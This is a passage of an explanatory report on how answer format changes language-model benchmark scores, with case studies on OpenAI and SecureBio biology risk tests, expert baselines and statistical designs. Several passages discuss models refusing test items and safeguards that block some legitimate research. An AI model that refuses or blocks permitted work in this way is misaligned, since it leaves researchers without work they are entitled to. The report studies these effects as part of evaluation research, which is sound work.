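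The answer-text version also leaves out 197 of the full test's questions. Llama answered 36 more questions correctly than Tulu on the full test and 38 fewer on the answer-text version. If the format had made no difference on the shared questions, Llama would have had to answer 74 more of the omitted questions correctly than Tulu, a lead of almost 38 percentage points, which is hard to believe when the two models are otherwise so close. The format probably contributed to the reversal, but the evidence is only suggestive until someone runs both models on the same questions in both formats.

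OLMo 2 7B shows a weaker form of the pattern. Its instruction-tuned version scores 0.9 points below the base model on the full test and 2.4 points above it on answer text. Both differences are well within sampling error, but a developer who looked at only one format would have reached a different conclusion about whether the tuning helped depending on which format it was.

### Learning about authors who do not exist

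Invented facts make a cleaner test because a model can't have learned them before the experiment. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each of 200 fictitious authors, based on an existing collection of invented biographies. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before that collection, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on questions they had held back. Its accuracy on the held-back questions rose significantly, although learning where one imaginary novelist was born doesn't help a model work out where another was born.

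Feng and colleagues blame accidental regularities in the collection. The wrong options might, for instance, share a style that the right ones lack. Phi-1.5 could also have learned to answer lettered questions more reliably, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A choice-only test on the held-back questions would help separate them, because if Phi-1.5 had become better at using such clues, its score should rise even with the stems hidden.

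Another possible, less interesting explanation is that the model used facts from training to help answer other questions about the same person. The researchers describe the questions as being about distinct people, but there are ten about each author. If they split the collection by question instead of by author, a random 500 questions would include at least one on 94% of the authors.

When some authors are held out of training, the gain on questions about them gives a baseline for the gain on questions about the authors in the training set. In a hypothetical case, if training raised a model's score from 30% to 80% on the authors in the training set and from 30% to 50% on the others, at least 20 of the 50 points gained would not come from the facts taught. The remaining 30 points would be a better estimate of what the model learned about the authors, provided the two sets of questions are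 equally difficult and practice helps equally with both.

### Multiple choice as a detector of what was not learned

Researchers also use multiple choice to find out which training examples a model failed to learn. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, fine-tuned models and then tested them on their training examples. Free-text responses are hard to mark, so they converted each one into a multiple-choice item, with the original response as the right option and several plausible but wrong alternatives. The model answered each item five times. An example counted as unlearned if fewer than 20% of the attempts were right, meaning none of the five. By this measure, an average of 15.3% of examples across ten datasets remained unlearned after training converged.

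This threshold misses many failures. A model that guesses afresh each time among four options has a 0.75⁵, or about 24%, chance of being wrong five times in a row, so the detector would miss about 76% of the examples the model knew nothing about. If the model always repeated its first guess, the detector would flag 75% of them. If the model purely guessed on every unlearned example, and the detector flagged nothing else, a detected rate of 15.3% would correspond to a true rate of between 20% and 65%.

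Clues in the options can also hide failures. In the example printed by Xue and colleagues, the prompt asks what deep learning is. The correct option, which describes it as a machine learning method based on neural networks, is the longest of the four, and one of the others is "is a rule-based system". A model could use these clues to choose correctly without having learned to write the explanation, which was the purpose of the training.

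The detector can also err in the other direction. A model trained to write explanations may become worse at choosing letters, and so fail items whose answers it could write out. An alternative answer that is too close to correct would have the same effect. Xue and colleagues found that the flagged examples stayed the same across random seeds. This rules out some kinds of noise, but a fixed preference for the letter D would be just as stable across seeds.

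Facts become available in different formats at different times. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts through a model's main training and found that they typically became retrievable by sentence completion after 70,000 steps, but by multiple choice only after 99,000. Between those points, a multiple-choice test would miss facts that the model could already supply in a completion.

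The opposite mismatch also occurred. Researchers took facts the model could already retrieve in another form and checked whether it could also retrieve them in the target format by the expected step. It could do so for 72.3% of the facts tested by multiple choice and 31.9% of those tested by sentence completion. These results come from the main phase of training, not fine-tuning, but they give reason to doubt that a model that passes a multiple-choice check can also produce the fact in writing.

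Some of the failures that Xue and colleagues found do look like missing knowledge. They measured the share of the base model's knowledge gaps on MedQA that the training had covered. Increasing the number of passes through the fine-tuning examples from two to ten raised this share from 65.3% to 66.8%. Training the model on background documents about the missing topics before fine-tuning raised it to 82.1%. These documents, which were encyclopaedia entries and similar texts, offer little practice at choosing answer letters, so practice with the format probably doesn't explain that improvement.

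### Practice with the layout of a written answer

Models can also practise the format of a free-response test. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write instructions for everyday goals, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker. The model must write a set number of steps, each a single concise sentence, and a judge model checks for any failure that would prevent the user from reaching the goal. Training could raise the score by teaching this layout without making the instructions more useful.

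Answer length was the most obvious possible confound. Chang and colleagues trained three models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the judge's approval, the correct step format and staying close to the length of a reference answer. Without the length reward, answers grew to 1.34 to 1.53 times the reference length and scores rose sharply. With it, answers stayed near the reference length and the three models still gained 10 to 13 points. The gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, so they did not depend on one particular judge.

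To test whether the remaining gains came from the layout, the team took copies of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in its main training. They fine-tuned each copy to imitate the same example answers, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. Early copies should learn a layout about as easily as late ones, whereas better instructions should depend on what the model has learned about the world.

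| Stage of post-training | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Between 3.4 and 5.4 points for every copy |
| Reinforcement learning | From 3.6 points for the copy at 10% of main training to 20.3 for the finished model |

Practice with a layout would explain the steady gain from supervised fine-tuning. The growing gain from reinforcement learning is harder to explain that way. One objection is that the earliest copies may have gained little, whatever the training taught, because they wrote too few acceptable answers for the rewards to work on. But Chang and colleagues also found that layout errors, such as a wrong number of steps, levelled off early in main training while scores kept rising. The later copies gained the most even though they had few such errors left to correct.

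Reinforcement learning makes the better answers among those a model already produces more likely, so it may have made the model use its existing knowledge more reliably without teaching it new facts. That would be a real improvement in ability, distinct from practice with the format.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether models could score well because they had read the web pages the tasks came from. They varied how often those pages appeared in a late phase of training, from never to ten times. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's perplexity on the pages fell from 10.4 to 1.4, so it had nearly memorised them. Its score on the matching tasks rose from 14.0 with no exposure to 17.3 with one, and was 16.5 with ten. The 32-billion-parameter model gained about 6 points at most. Having read the pages could therefore explain a few points of improvement, but not the 20 points that the finished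 7-billion-parameter model gained from reinforcement learning.

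## Biology tests in developers' safety reports

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI thinks laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment failed, is one of the main things a novice would lack. One of its tests for this skill is ProtocolQA, which the research organisation FutureHouse wrote as a multiple-choice test. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added and describes the result, and the test-taker has to identify the fix.

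### ProtocolQA with and without its options

In September 2024, OpenAI reported that the final version of o1-preview scored 81% on a multiple-choice biology test, compared with 57% for GPT-4o and about 20% for random guessing. FutureHouse's human experts, who could search the web, had scored about 79%. OpenAI still concluded that o1-preview could not meaningfully help a novice create a biological threat, because doing so takes hands-on skills that a model cannot replace.

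An outside critic replied that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. ProtocolQA plausibly met the first condition, since picking a fix from a list is easier than coaching a beginner through an experiment. But o1-preview had matched the experts, so it had not failed. Neither of the other two tests that OpenAI cited clearly met both conditions. On a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, a near-final version scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no expert score to compare it with. On a DNA cloning test, it clearly failed, scoring 39% against 60% for experts, but that test was built for professional research and may be harder than anything a novice would need to do.

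OpenAI has since turned 108 of the ProtocolQA questions into free-response items. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this makes the test "harder and more realistic". Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the new version, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as its threshold. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update OpenAI published in August.

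| | Multiple choice | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 20% | about 0% |
| Experts | about 79% | 54% (80th percentile) |
| Models | GPT-4o 57%, o1-preview 81% | GPT-5.6 Sol 44.1%, GPT-6 Astra 41.4% |

GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released by September 2026, scored about half as high as o1-preview had two years earlier. Experts also scored lower, with the typical scientist getting no more than 54% in the second group, compared with 79% in the first. If the two groups were equally skilled, removing the answer options lowered the typical score by at least 25 percentage points. Guessing accounts for only about 5 of those points, because correcting 79% for guessing leaves 74%.

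With answer options, o1-preview scored 2 points above the experts, while Astra scored 13 points below them without options. This difference alone doesn't show that the options helped the models, because the expert baseline also changed. The first baseline appears to be an average, while the second is the score of someone who beat four fifths of the group. A model could rank the same among scientists and still go from just above the first baseline to well below the second.

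The free-response threshold is also imprecise. With 19 scientists, the 80th percentile lies near the fourth-best score, so one or two people could move it by several points. With 108 questions, each model's score has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. Astra's apparent decline from GPT-5.6 Sol is three questions, and Astra also refused some items. Counting refusals as correct, which OpenAI treats as an upper bound, raises Astra's score to 45.4%, still under the threshold.

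ProtocolQA is still used in its free-response form. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, published at the end of October 2026, lists it among the biology tests.

### The same questions in both formats

The ProtocolQA figures compare different models and different experts. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, held the models and the questions constant. The team, from the policy research organisation RAND, wanted to know whether a model could help a non-expert choose among specialised programs for biological design. They wrote 61 questions and put each to seven models three times in each format, with web search available. The models picked from a list of 53 program names in the multiple-choice version and had to name a suitable program themselves in the free-response version.

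Of the 61 questions, 32 asked only about a program's function, such as which program would be most useful for generating protein structures. All seven models scored slightly higher on these with the list than without it, and six scored above 80% with it. The other 29 questions described a design goal that carried some risk. The models scored lower on these in both formats, and again generally did better with the list.

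These gaps are far smaller than the 30 to 40 points that Raman and colleagues found for large models. The test's design may explain this, because a blind guess among 53 names succeeds about 2% of the time for each acceptable program, and a bare name gives a model little to reason backwards from. The biologists on the team also marked free responses generously in one respect, accepting any program that suited the task, even if it wasn't on the list, though they rejected answers that were too general.

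With 32 questions, each answer is worth about 3 percentage points, so a small gap for one model could easily be noise. Seven gaps in the same direction are less likely to be noise, but the models all answered the same questions, and one or two awkward items could have shifted every score the same way. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Lee and colleagues counted refused or blocked questions as wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had some of these in both formats, even on the plain questions. The open models seldom refused and still did slightly better with the list, so refusals don't fully explain the gap.

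### One chance in 32

Another of OpenAI's biology tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), uses the multiple-response format. It comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that also examines OpenAI's models before release. The test has 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories, some with images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it selects all the true statements and no others.

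Five true-or-false statements have 32 possible answer patterns, so a random guess gets all five right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary four-option question. With ten statements, the chance is one in 1,024. OpenAI's overview of its tests labels this one "MCQ" (multiple-choice question) and sets the threshold at 31%. A reader who assumed four ordinary options would think 31% was barely better than guessing, but it is about ten times the chance level for five statements.

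The all-or-nothing rule also magnifies differences in accuracy. If someone has the same probability p of judging each of five statements correctly, and the judgments are independent, the probability of getting the whole item right is p⁵.

| Statements judged correctly | Whole items correct | Comparable VCT result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Random guessing |
| 74% | 22% | Average of 36 virologists |
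| 79% | 31% | OpenAI's threshold |
| 91% | 62% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

On these assumptions, the virologists judged about three in four statements correctly, even though they averaged only 22% on whole items. GPT-6.2 Astra scores nearly three times as high on whole items but judges only about a quarter more of the statements correctly. The first column is only a rough guide, because real items differ in length and judgments about the same experiment are seldom independent.

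VCT scores rose through 2026. In April, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54%, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61%. SecureBio reports an error of 0.3 points for the GPT-5.5 score. That error presumably covers only the variation between repeated runs, because sampling 322 questions would alone give a standard error of almost 3 points.

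SecureBio has also written a second version, VCT-v2, which it describes as more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on one and 57.7% on the other. If the original had many giveaways like those in WMDP's guessable questions, the scores should have dropped, unless the new version is easier in some other way.

Refusals can change a VCT score about as much as a new model generation does. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own run when refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% when they counted as right. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, got 57.8% from a pre-release version. Excluding them can mislead when a model refuses a lot, because the questions it answers may be easier. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 after refusing more than 90% of the items.

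SecureBio's World-Class Bio is a set of 96 free-response questions on knowledge that only a few specialists hold. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6%, although Astra is ahead on VCT. This reversal is weak evidence about the effect of format, because the two tests cover different subjects and, with 96 questions, each World-Class Bio score has a standard error of about 5 points.

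### What an expert baseline cancels

Comparing a model with experts cancels only the part of the format effect that both share:

model's lead over experts = difference in ability + (model's gain from the format − experts' gain from the format)

The formula applies only if experts and models took the same version of the test. Comparing o1-preview's multiple-choice score of 81% with the free-response threshold of 54% would make the model appear 27 points ahead. Comparing Astra's free-response score of 41% with the experts' multiple-choice score of 79% would make Astra appear 38 points behind.

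Giving experts and models the same format doesn't guarantee that they gain equally from it. If the experts' 25-point gain from options on ProtocolQA is accurate, a hypothetical model that gained 35 points, which is within the range Raman and colleagues found, could overtake them. Such a model might score 45% without options, 9 points behind the experts, and 80% with options, 1 point ahead. A larger gain for models is plausible because a reasoning model can test every option against its own working, while a busy scientist may not bother.

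Multiple-response items could also make it easier for a model to pass, because people get tired and models don't. An expert who misreads one statement out of ten loses all credit for the item, which would lower the experts' baseline. People may have advantages too. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that the virologists who averaged 22.1% on VCT had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-fields, while a model has to answer every question.

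An individual expert's score can also be unreliable if the expert answered only part of the test. In the GPT-5.5 assessment, one expert outscored the model on World-Class Bio but had answered only two questions.

### False alarms and false reassurance

Answer options that inflate scores on such a test make a developer more likely to impose safeguards on a model that doesn't need them. The developer is also more likely to release a model without the safeguards it needs if the test's format is harder than the real task.

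How much evidence a developer should require depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth imposing when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are justified above a probability of 1/21, or about 5%, compared with 33% if a miss is only twice as bad.

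An invented example shows how the format enters. Before any testing, a developer gives a model a 30% chance of being dangerous. On the easier version of a test, dangerous models pass 98% of the time and harmless ones 40%. On the harder version, the figures are 50% and 2%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model is dangerous after each result:

| Version | After a pass | After a fail |
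|---|---|---|
| Easier | 51% | 1% |
| Harder | 91% | 18% |

With the 5% cut-off, failing the easier test clears the model, but failing the harder one does not, because 18% is still above the cut-off. The harder test therefore cannot change the decision. With the 33% cut-off, the harder test becomes useful because failing it is enough to clear the model and passing it seldom raises a false alarm.

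OpenAI made ProtocolQA more realistic, which makes a high score more convincing evidence that a model is dangerous but a low score less convincing evidence that it is safe. A low score on a hard test can still be convincing if the developer sets the pass mark low enough that dangerous models rarely fall below it. Free response is also not always the harder format, since models did better without options on some safety tests.

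A useful model can also do badly on a hard test for several reasons. On ProtocolQA, a model that suggests three fixes may fail the item even if one of them is right, though someone in a laboratory could try all three. On VCT, a model that correctly judges nine of a question's ten statements gets no credit for that question. People can also get more out of a model than it produces unaided. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that GPT-4o raised novices' scores on long biology questions from 20–30% with the internet alone to 50–70%. The next month it reported that GPT-4o scored around 0% on such questions by itself, although the questions or the marking may have changed.

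OpenAI doesn't rest its decision on any single test. GPT-6 Astra took four tests for High capability, and all four thresholds come from human experts:

| Test | Format | Threshold | Astra | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | Multiple response | 31.0 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA | Free response | 54.0 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | Four options | 80.0 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
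| TroubleshootingBench | Free response | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as passes and treats Astra as High, so ProtocolQA's format did not affect the outcome. The tacit-knowledge pass depends on how refusals are scored. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused, or only partly answered, another 16. Excluding those 16 gives a score of 86%, which also clears the threshold. TroubleshootingBench shows that a free-response format alone does not keep Astra's score below that of experts.

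The format could soon matter more. OpenAI believes that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, and is considering retiring both. That would leave VCT, which Astra passes, and ProtocolQA, which it fails. In August, OpenAI applied a majority rule to a different group of biology tests. Under such a rule, one pass and one fail would produce no majority, and the choice between multiple response and free response might decide the result.

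Developers have leaned towards accepting false alarms. OpenAI activated its safeguards for High biological capability for a version of ChatGPT that can use a browser and other tools, while acknowledging in its report, *chatgpt agent*, that it lacked "definitive evidence" of the danger. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. After a false alarm, the safeguards block some legitimate research, but the loss may be modest. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on, the model answered 99% of harmless biology prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones.

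### Skills that no question format reaches

Changing a test's format doesn't help if the test measures the wrong skill. Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed eight developers' biological risk evaluations to see how well they addressed the objections of the people most sceptical of the danger. Sceptics argue that making a weapon depends on manual skill learned through experiments, access to expensive laboratories that are hard to set up unnoticed, and repeated testing in the physical world. Written questions measure almost none of this, whether or not they are multiple-choice.

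Ho and Berg also criticise ProtocolQA specifically, because its planted errors may not resemble the mistakes people really make and because someone with bad intentions could simply look up the correct published procedure. Both points also apply to the free-response version. TroubleshootingBench comes closer to addressing these criticisms. For that test, scientists wrote down procedures they had used, changed several steps in any that came from a publication, and described realistic mistakes and the failures they caused.

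Ho and Berg think the sceptics overstate their case. Expert virologists do not seem to rate manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. Some unwritten know-how can be put into words, and Ho and Berg consider VCT more informative than ProtocolQA or WMDP because it tests for that know-how. Many people already have access to a suitable laboratory. They conclude that a poor score on the public tests is a good sign, that a high score is very hard to interpret, and that Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. A poor score is more reassuring on the easier tests. Virologists average only 22% on VCT, so a model that scored 15% might still know enough to help a beginner.

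Some evaluators have started to test whether models can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Lee and colleagues at RAND had the same seven models operate two of the biological programs, one that predicts how viral mutations evade immunity and one that designs proteins. The models could often carry out the basic steps, but most could not do so every time, frequently because they mishandled data. They were better at choosing the right program than at running it reliably. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes newer exploratory tests, including one where the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments and one where it carries out a simulated laboratory workflow.

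A simulation still leaves out the model's human user, who would do the laboratory work. Trials with people in real laboratories would include that user, and OpenAI says that further trials like these could change its assessment of Astra. Ho and Berg expect even these trials to be open to dispute. A trial that provides the laboratory or sets too simple a task will exaggerate how much a model helps, while one that lasts a few weeks may understate what a determined group could achieve with more time.

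## Designing an evaluation that separates format from ability

Many of the comparisons so far changed something besides the format. The answer-text version of WMDP has different questions from the robust version, OpenAI set the threshold for free-response ProtocolQA with a new group of experts, and Gringras used one grader for letters and another for open-ended responses. A crossed design avoids these problems because every model answers every question in every format.

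A simple crossed design might use 1,000 questions, each asked with and without its options. With options, a model answers each question four times, once per rotation of the option order. Without options, it answers the same prompt four times, so that random variation averages out to a similar degree in both formats. Each model produces 8,000 responses. The same design works for fine-tuning methods, ideally with several training runs per method, since any single run may do well by chance.

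### Calculating the interaction

To keep the arithmetic short, take the earlier invented models, A (70% with options and 45% without) and B (65% and 50%), and suppose that each answers 1,000 questions once in each format. A model's gain from the options on one question is its mark with them minus its mark without them, so it is 1, 0 or −1. Subtracting B's gain from A's gives a number d for each question. These counts are invented:

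| d | Questions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 25 | A was right only with options, B only without |
| +1 | 200 | Only A gained, or only B lost |
| 0 | 640 | The options made the same difference to both, or none |
| −1 | 120 | Only B gained, or only A lost |
| −2 | 15 | B was right only with options, A only without |

The interaction is the average of d, and its standard error comes from the spread of d:

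interaction = (2×25 + 200 − 120 − 2×15) / 1,000 = 0.10

variance of d = (4×25 + 200 + 120 + 4×15) / 1,000 − 0.10² = 0.47

standard error = √(0.47 / 1,000) = 0.022

The interaction is therefore 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 14. Treating the four scores as independent would raise the standard error from 2.2 points to 3.1, because it ignores that a hard question tends to be hard for both models and in both formats. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing scores by question in this way whenever two models are compared on the same questions.

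When a model answers each of 1,000 questions four times, its score on each question is the average of the four answers. Counting the 4,000 answers as separate questions would make the result look more precise than it is. Questions that share a passage or a topic also aren't independent. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

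The number of pairs grows quickly with more models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and about two of those would show a significant interaction by chance even if none existed. Researchers should therefore name the pairs they care about in advance or require stronger evidence for each.

### How many questions a 3-point interaction takes

Miller's formula for sample size carries over directly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of d / (interaction to detect)²

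The 1.96 sets a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With a variance of 0.47, detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 4,100 questions, a 5-point interaction about 1,500, and a 10-point interaction about 370.

The variance of 0.47 is a realistic guess. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models on a question is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. For the invented models, that gives 0.22 with options and 0.25 without, which add up to 0.47 if the differences vary independently. By the same rule, detecting a 3-point gap within one format takes about 1,900 questions, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes roughly twice as many.

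Most of the tests in the earlier cases are too small for this. At the same variance, the smallest interaction that could be reliably detected is about 5 points with WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and about 18 points with ProtocolQA's 108 questions.

An evaluation can use fewer questions if each model answers every question several times. Wang found that randomness in the models' answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. If half of the 0.47 came from random answers and option orders, averaging four responses per format would cut the requirement from 4,100 questions to about 2,600. This takes more model calls, but they usually cost less than questions written by experts. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, is not a substitute, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the part of the variance that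 repetition cannot remove.

A non-significant result doesn't establish that the interaction is zero. To show that it is close to zero, researchers can choose a margin in advance and check whether the whole confidence interval falls inside it. Gringras did this for scaffold effects with a 2-point margin. With a 3-point margin and a true interaction of zero, a test based on the usual 90% interval needs about 4,500 questions to succeed 80% of the time.

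### What to hold fixed and what to report

Researchers should use the same questions in both formats and, before running a model, remove any that make no sense without answer options. The instructions, solved examples, tools, temperature and reasoning limit should also match, apart from the options and the sentence that tells the model how to respond. Even with the same limit, models tend to write more when they see options, so the report should give the actual length of their reasoning. A third condition, in which the model sees the options only after it has reasoned, is also useful.

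The grader is the hardest part to hold fixed. One solution is to ask for the answer in words in both formats and grade all responses by answer matching against the same reference. The evaluator can still record the chosen letter to check whether the model matched its answer to the right option.

A single grader can still bias the comparison if it is more lenient towards one model's writing. Suppose a program marks the multiple-choice letters perfectly, while a judge marks the free responses. The judge accepts 95% of right answers from either model, 5% of B's wrong answers and 15% of A's. B's free-response score stays at 50%, but A's rises from 45% to 51%, and the 10-point interaction shrinks to 4. Adding more questions would reduce random error but would not remove this bias.

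If people mark a sample of each model's responses, researchers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them:

true score = (judge's score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

For A, that is (0.51 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), which recovers the 45%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such error rates in a fuller statistical estimate and lets them vary across parts of the test.

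The judge's instructions also matter. Anand had judges score the same material with a general scoring guide and with the benchmark's own template, which has a finer scale and reference answers. The template cut the number of judges needed for a reliable ranking from 18 to three. When judges compared two responses directly, one judge was enough, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

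A complete report would give the interaction with its standard error, each model's score in each format before and after chance correction, the flip rate across option orders, and the number of questions removed. It would also count refusals and unreadable responses separately and give the grader's error rates. Only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Standard errors can also be too small if they don't account for the choice of judge and prompt. They were 53% to 70% too small in the safety and ideology examples in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

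### Statistical models of questions and formats

Item response theory (IRT), a method from human testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Adding the format to its simplest version gives

log odds of a right answer = model's ability + question's easiness + format effect + extra for this model in this format

where the odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. Researchers can add another term for each question in each format, because some questions are easier to guess from their options than others.

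An interaction in percentages can disappear in log odds. Suppose that removing the options lowers one model's score from 90% to 80% and another's from 60% to 40%. The second model loses 10 points more, but both models' odds fall by the same factor of 2.25. A developer whose pass mark is a percentage needs the interaction in percentages, while a researcher asking whether the format affects two models differently, apart from their starting levels, may prefer log odds.

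If all the data come from one format, this equation cannot separate a model's ability from its format-specific advantage, because adding any amount to one term and subtracting it from the other would not change any prediction.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, fitted a related kind of statistical model to results from 22 language models. It treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, so the margin of error is wider for claims about similar questions than for claims about only those on the test. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. In its summary, *New Report*, the US standards agency NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which the language models averaged about 83%. Their answers to the same question were less consistent for questions about logical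 validity than for questions about a table, so repeating each question would remove more of the noise from the logic task.

### What moved a model from 396th to 814th

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, added a map to IRT. Every model and every question gets a position in two dimensions, and a model does better on the questions near it:

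log odds of a right answer = model's ability + question's easiness − distance between them

They fitted this to the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Questions with the same correct answer often ended up close together. On one task, a model correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No", while another model did the reverse. Each model probably gave the same answer to every question.

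Luo and colleagues then estimated how much better or worse each model does when the correct answer is "Yes", "A" or any of 39 other possibilities. A model's answer part is the average of these effects over all the questions. A variant of the small model Phi-3-mini got 3,253 questions right and a large model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 3,239, but their answer parts had opposite signs. Excluding the answer part moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

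These changes in rank depend on Luo and colleagues' convention that each model's effects average zero across the 41 possible answers. Under that convention, excluding the answer part is like treating all 41 answers as equally common. Seventeen of those answers are numbers from a single counting task, which supplies 4% of the questions but gets 41% of the weight. If the effects averaged zero across the questions instead, every model's answer part would be zero and no model would change rank. When they let the effects differ by task, the median change fell to 22 places and the Phi model ranked 615th.

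The answer part is therefore what a model gains or loses from the particular mix of right answers on the test. This can come from a preference for a letter, but also from real skill at the tasks where certain answers are common, so the Phi model's rank of 814th is not its rank with the format effect removed.

A smaller crossed experiment in the same paper shows why a statistical adjustment can't replace a second format. Luo and colleagues tested open models on 2,399 questions, both by letter scoring and by scoring the text of options listed without letters. Across 17 models, the two rankings correlated at 0.98. Adjusting the letter scores for the models' letter effects lowered their correlation with the text-based ranking to 0.88.

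### Two abilities or two formats?

In September 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *BenchMIRT*, which uses a version of item response theory (IRT) that estimates several abilities for each model. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which it interprets as safety and general reasoning.

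Scores on BBQ and WMDP, two benchmarks from Ai2's safety suite, followed the reasoning dimension more closely than the safety dimension. Models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower on WMDP because the suite counts a failure to give the hazardous knowledge as the desired result. This fits the idea that WMDP measures knowledge and test-taking ability more than willingness to help with harm.

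The answer format, which BenchMIRT does not model, could account for part of this pattern. BBQ and WMDP are multiple-choice tests, whereas the tests that followed the safety dimension mostly prompt a model to write something harmful. Format can't be the whole explanation, since harmless written requests in one of the safety tests also followed the reasoning dimension. Running BBQ and WMDP in free-response form would show how much of their link to reasoning depends on the answer options.

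### Saying what a score is supposed to mean

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every evaluation depends on a theory of capability, which researchers usually leave unstated. Researchers who report average accuracy assume that a score is the true ability plus random error. But a change of wording, settings or context can shift a model's score systematically, and averaging over more questions worded in the same style does not remove the shift.

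To measure the effect of wording, Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models 20 rephrasings of each question on eight tasks. Scores on the original wording differed from the average over the rephrasings by up to 15 points, and whether they were higher or lower depended on the model and task. On individual questions, the typical deviation from the average was 10 to 50 points. In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on graduate-level science. The researchers also reordered the answer options when a question had them, so these figures don't isolate the effect of wording.

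Evaluators who use only one wording in a crossed design could mistake a model's difficulty with that wording for an effect of the format. Using several wordings in both formats guards against this.

Jo and Wilson also describe statistical models that represent ability as a set of skills. Each question has a guess rate, the chance of a right answer without the required skills, and a slip rate, the chance of a wrong answer despite having them. These rates are a natural way to describe the effects of answer format. Removing the four options lowers the guess rate from at least 25% to almost zero for most questions, and an AI model that struggles with option letters has a high slip rate when it must choose one.

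Jo and Wilson propose that researchers publish an evaluation card stating what a higher score means, which skills the tasks require, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory. One objection is that developers use benchmarks mainly for quick feedback and don't need a theory for that. They accept this use, but point out that people often later cite such scores as evidence of scientific progress or safety.

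### The case for fixing multiple choice

In their 2025 paper on multiple-choice evaluation, Balepur and colleagues accept most criticisms of the format but argue for improving it with methods from educational testing. Their proposals start with question writing, where educators use checklists to catch ambiguous stems, missing context and distractors that could be correct. The same person or process should write the right and wrong options, since differences in style give answers away. Models get their highest known score on choice-only tests with HellaSwag, which pairs endings written by people with distractors written by models.

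A contrast set tests whether a model's answer depends on the question. It keeps the options and changes the question so that a different option becomes correct. With the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz, the two questions could be "What makes up most of Earth's core?" and "What is most common in beach sand?" A model that relies on the options alone will give the same answer to both and get at most one right.

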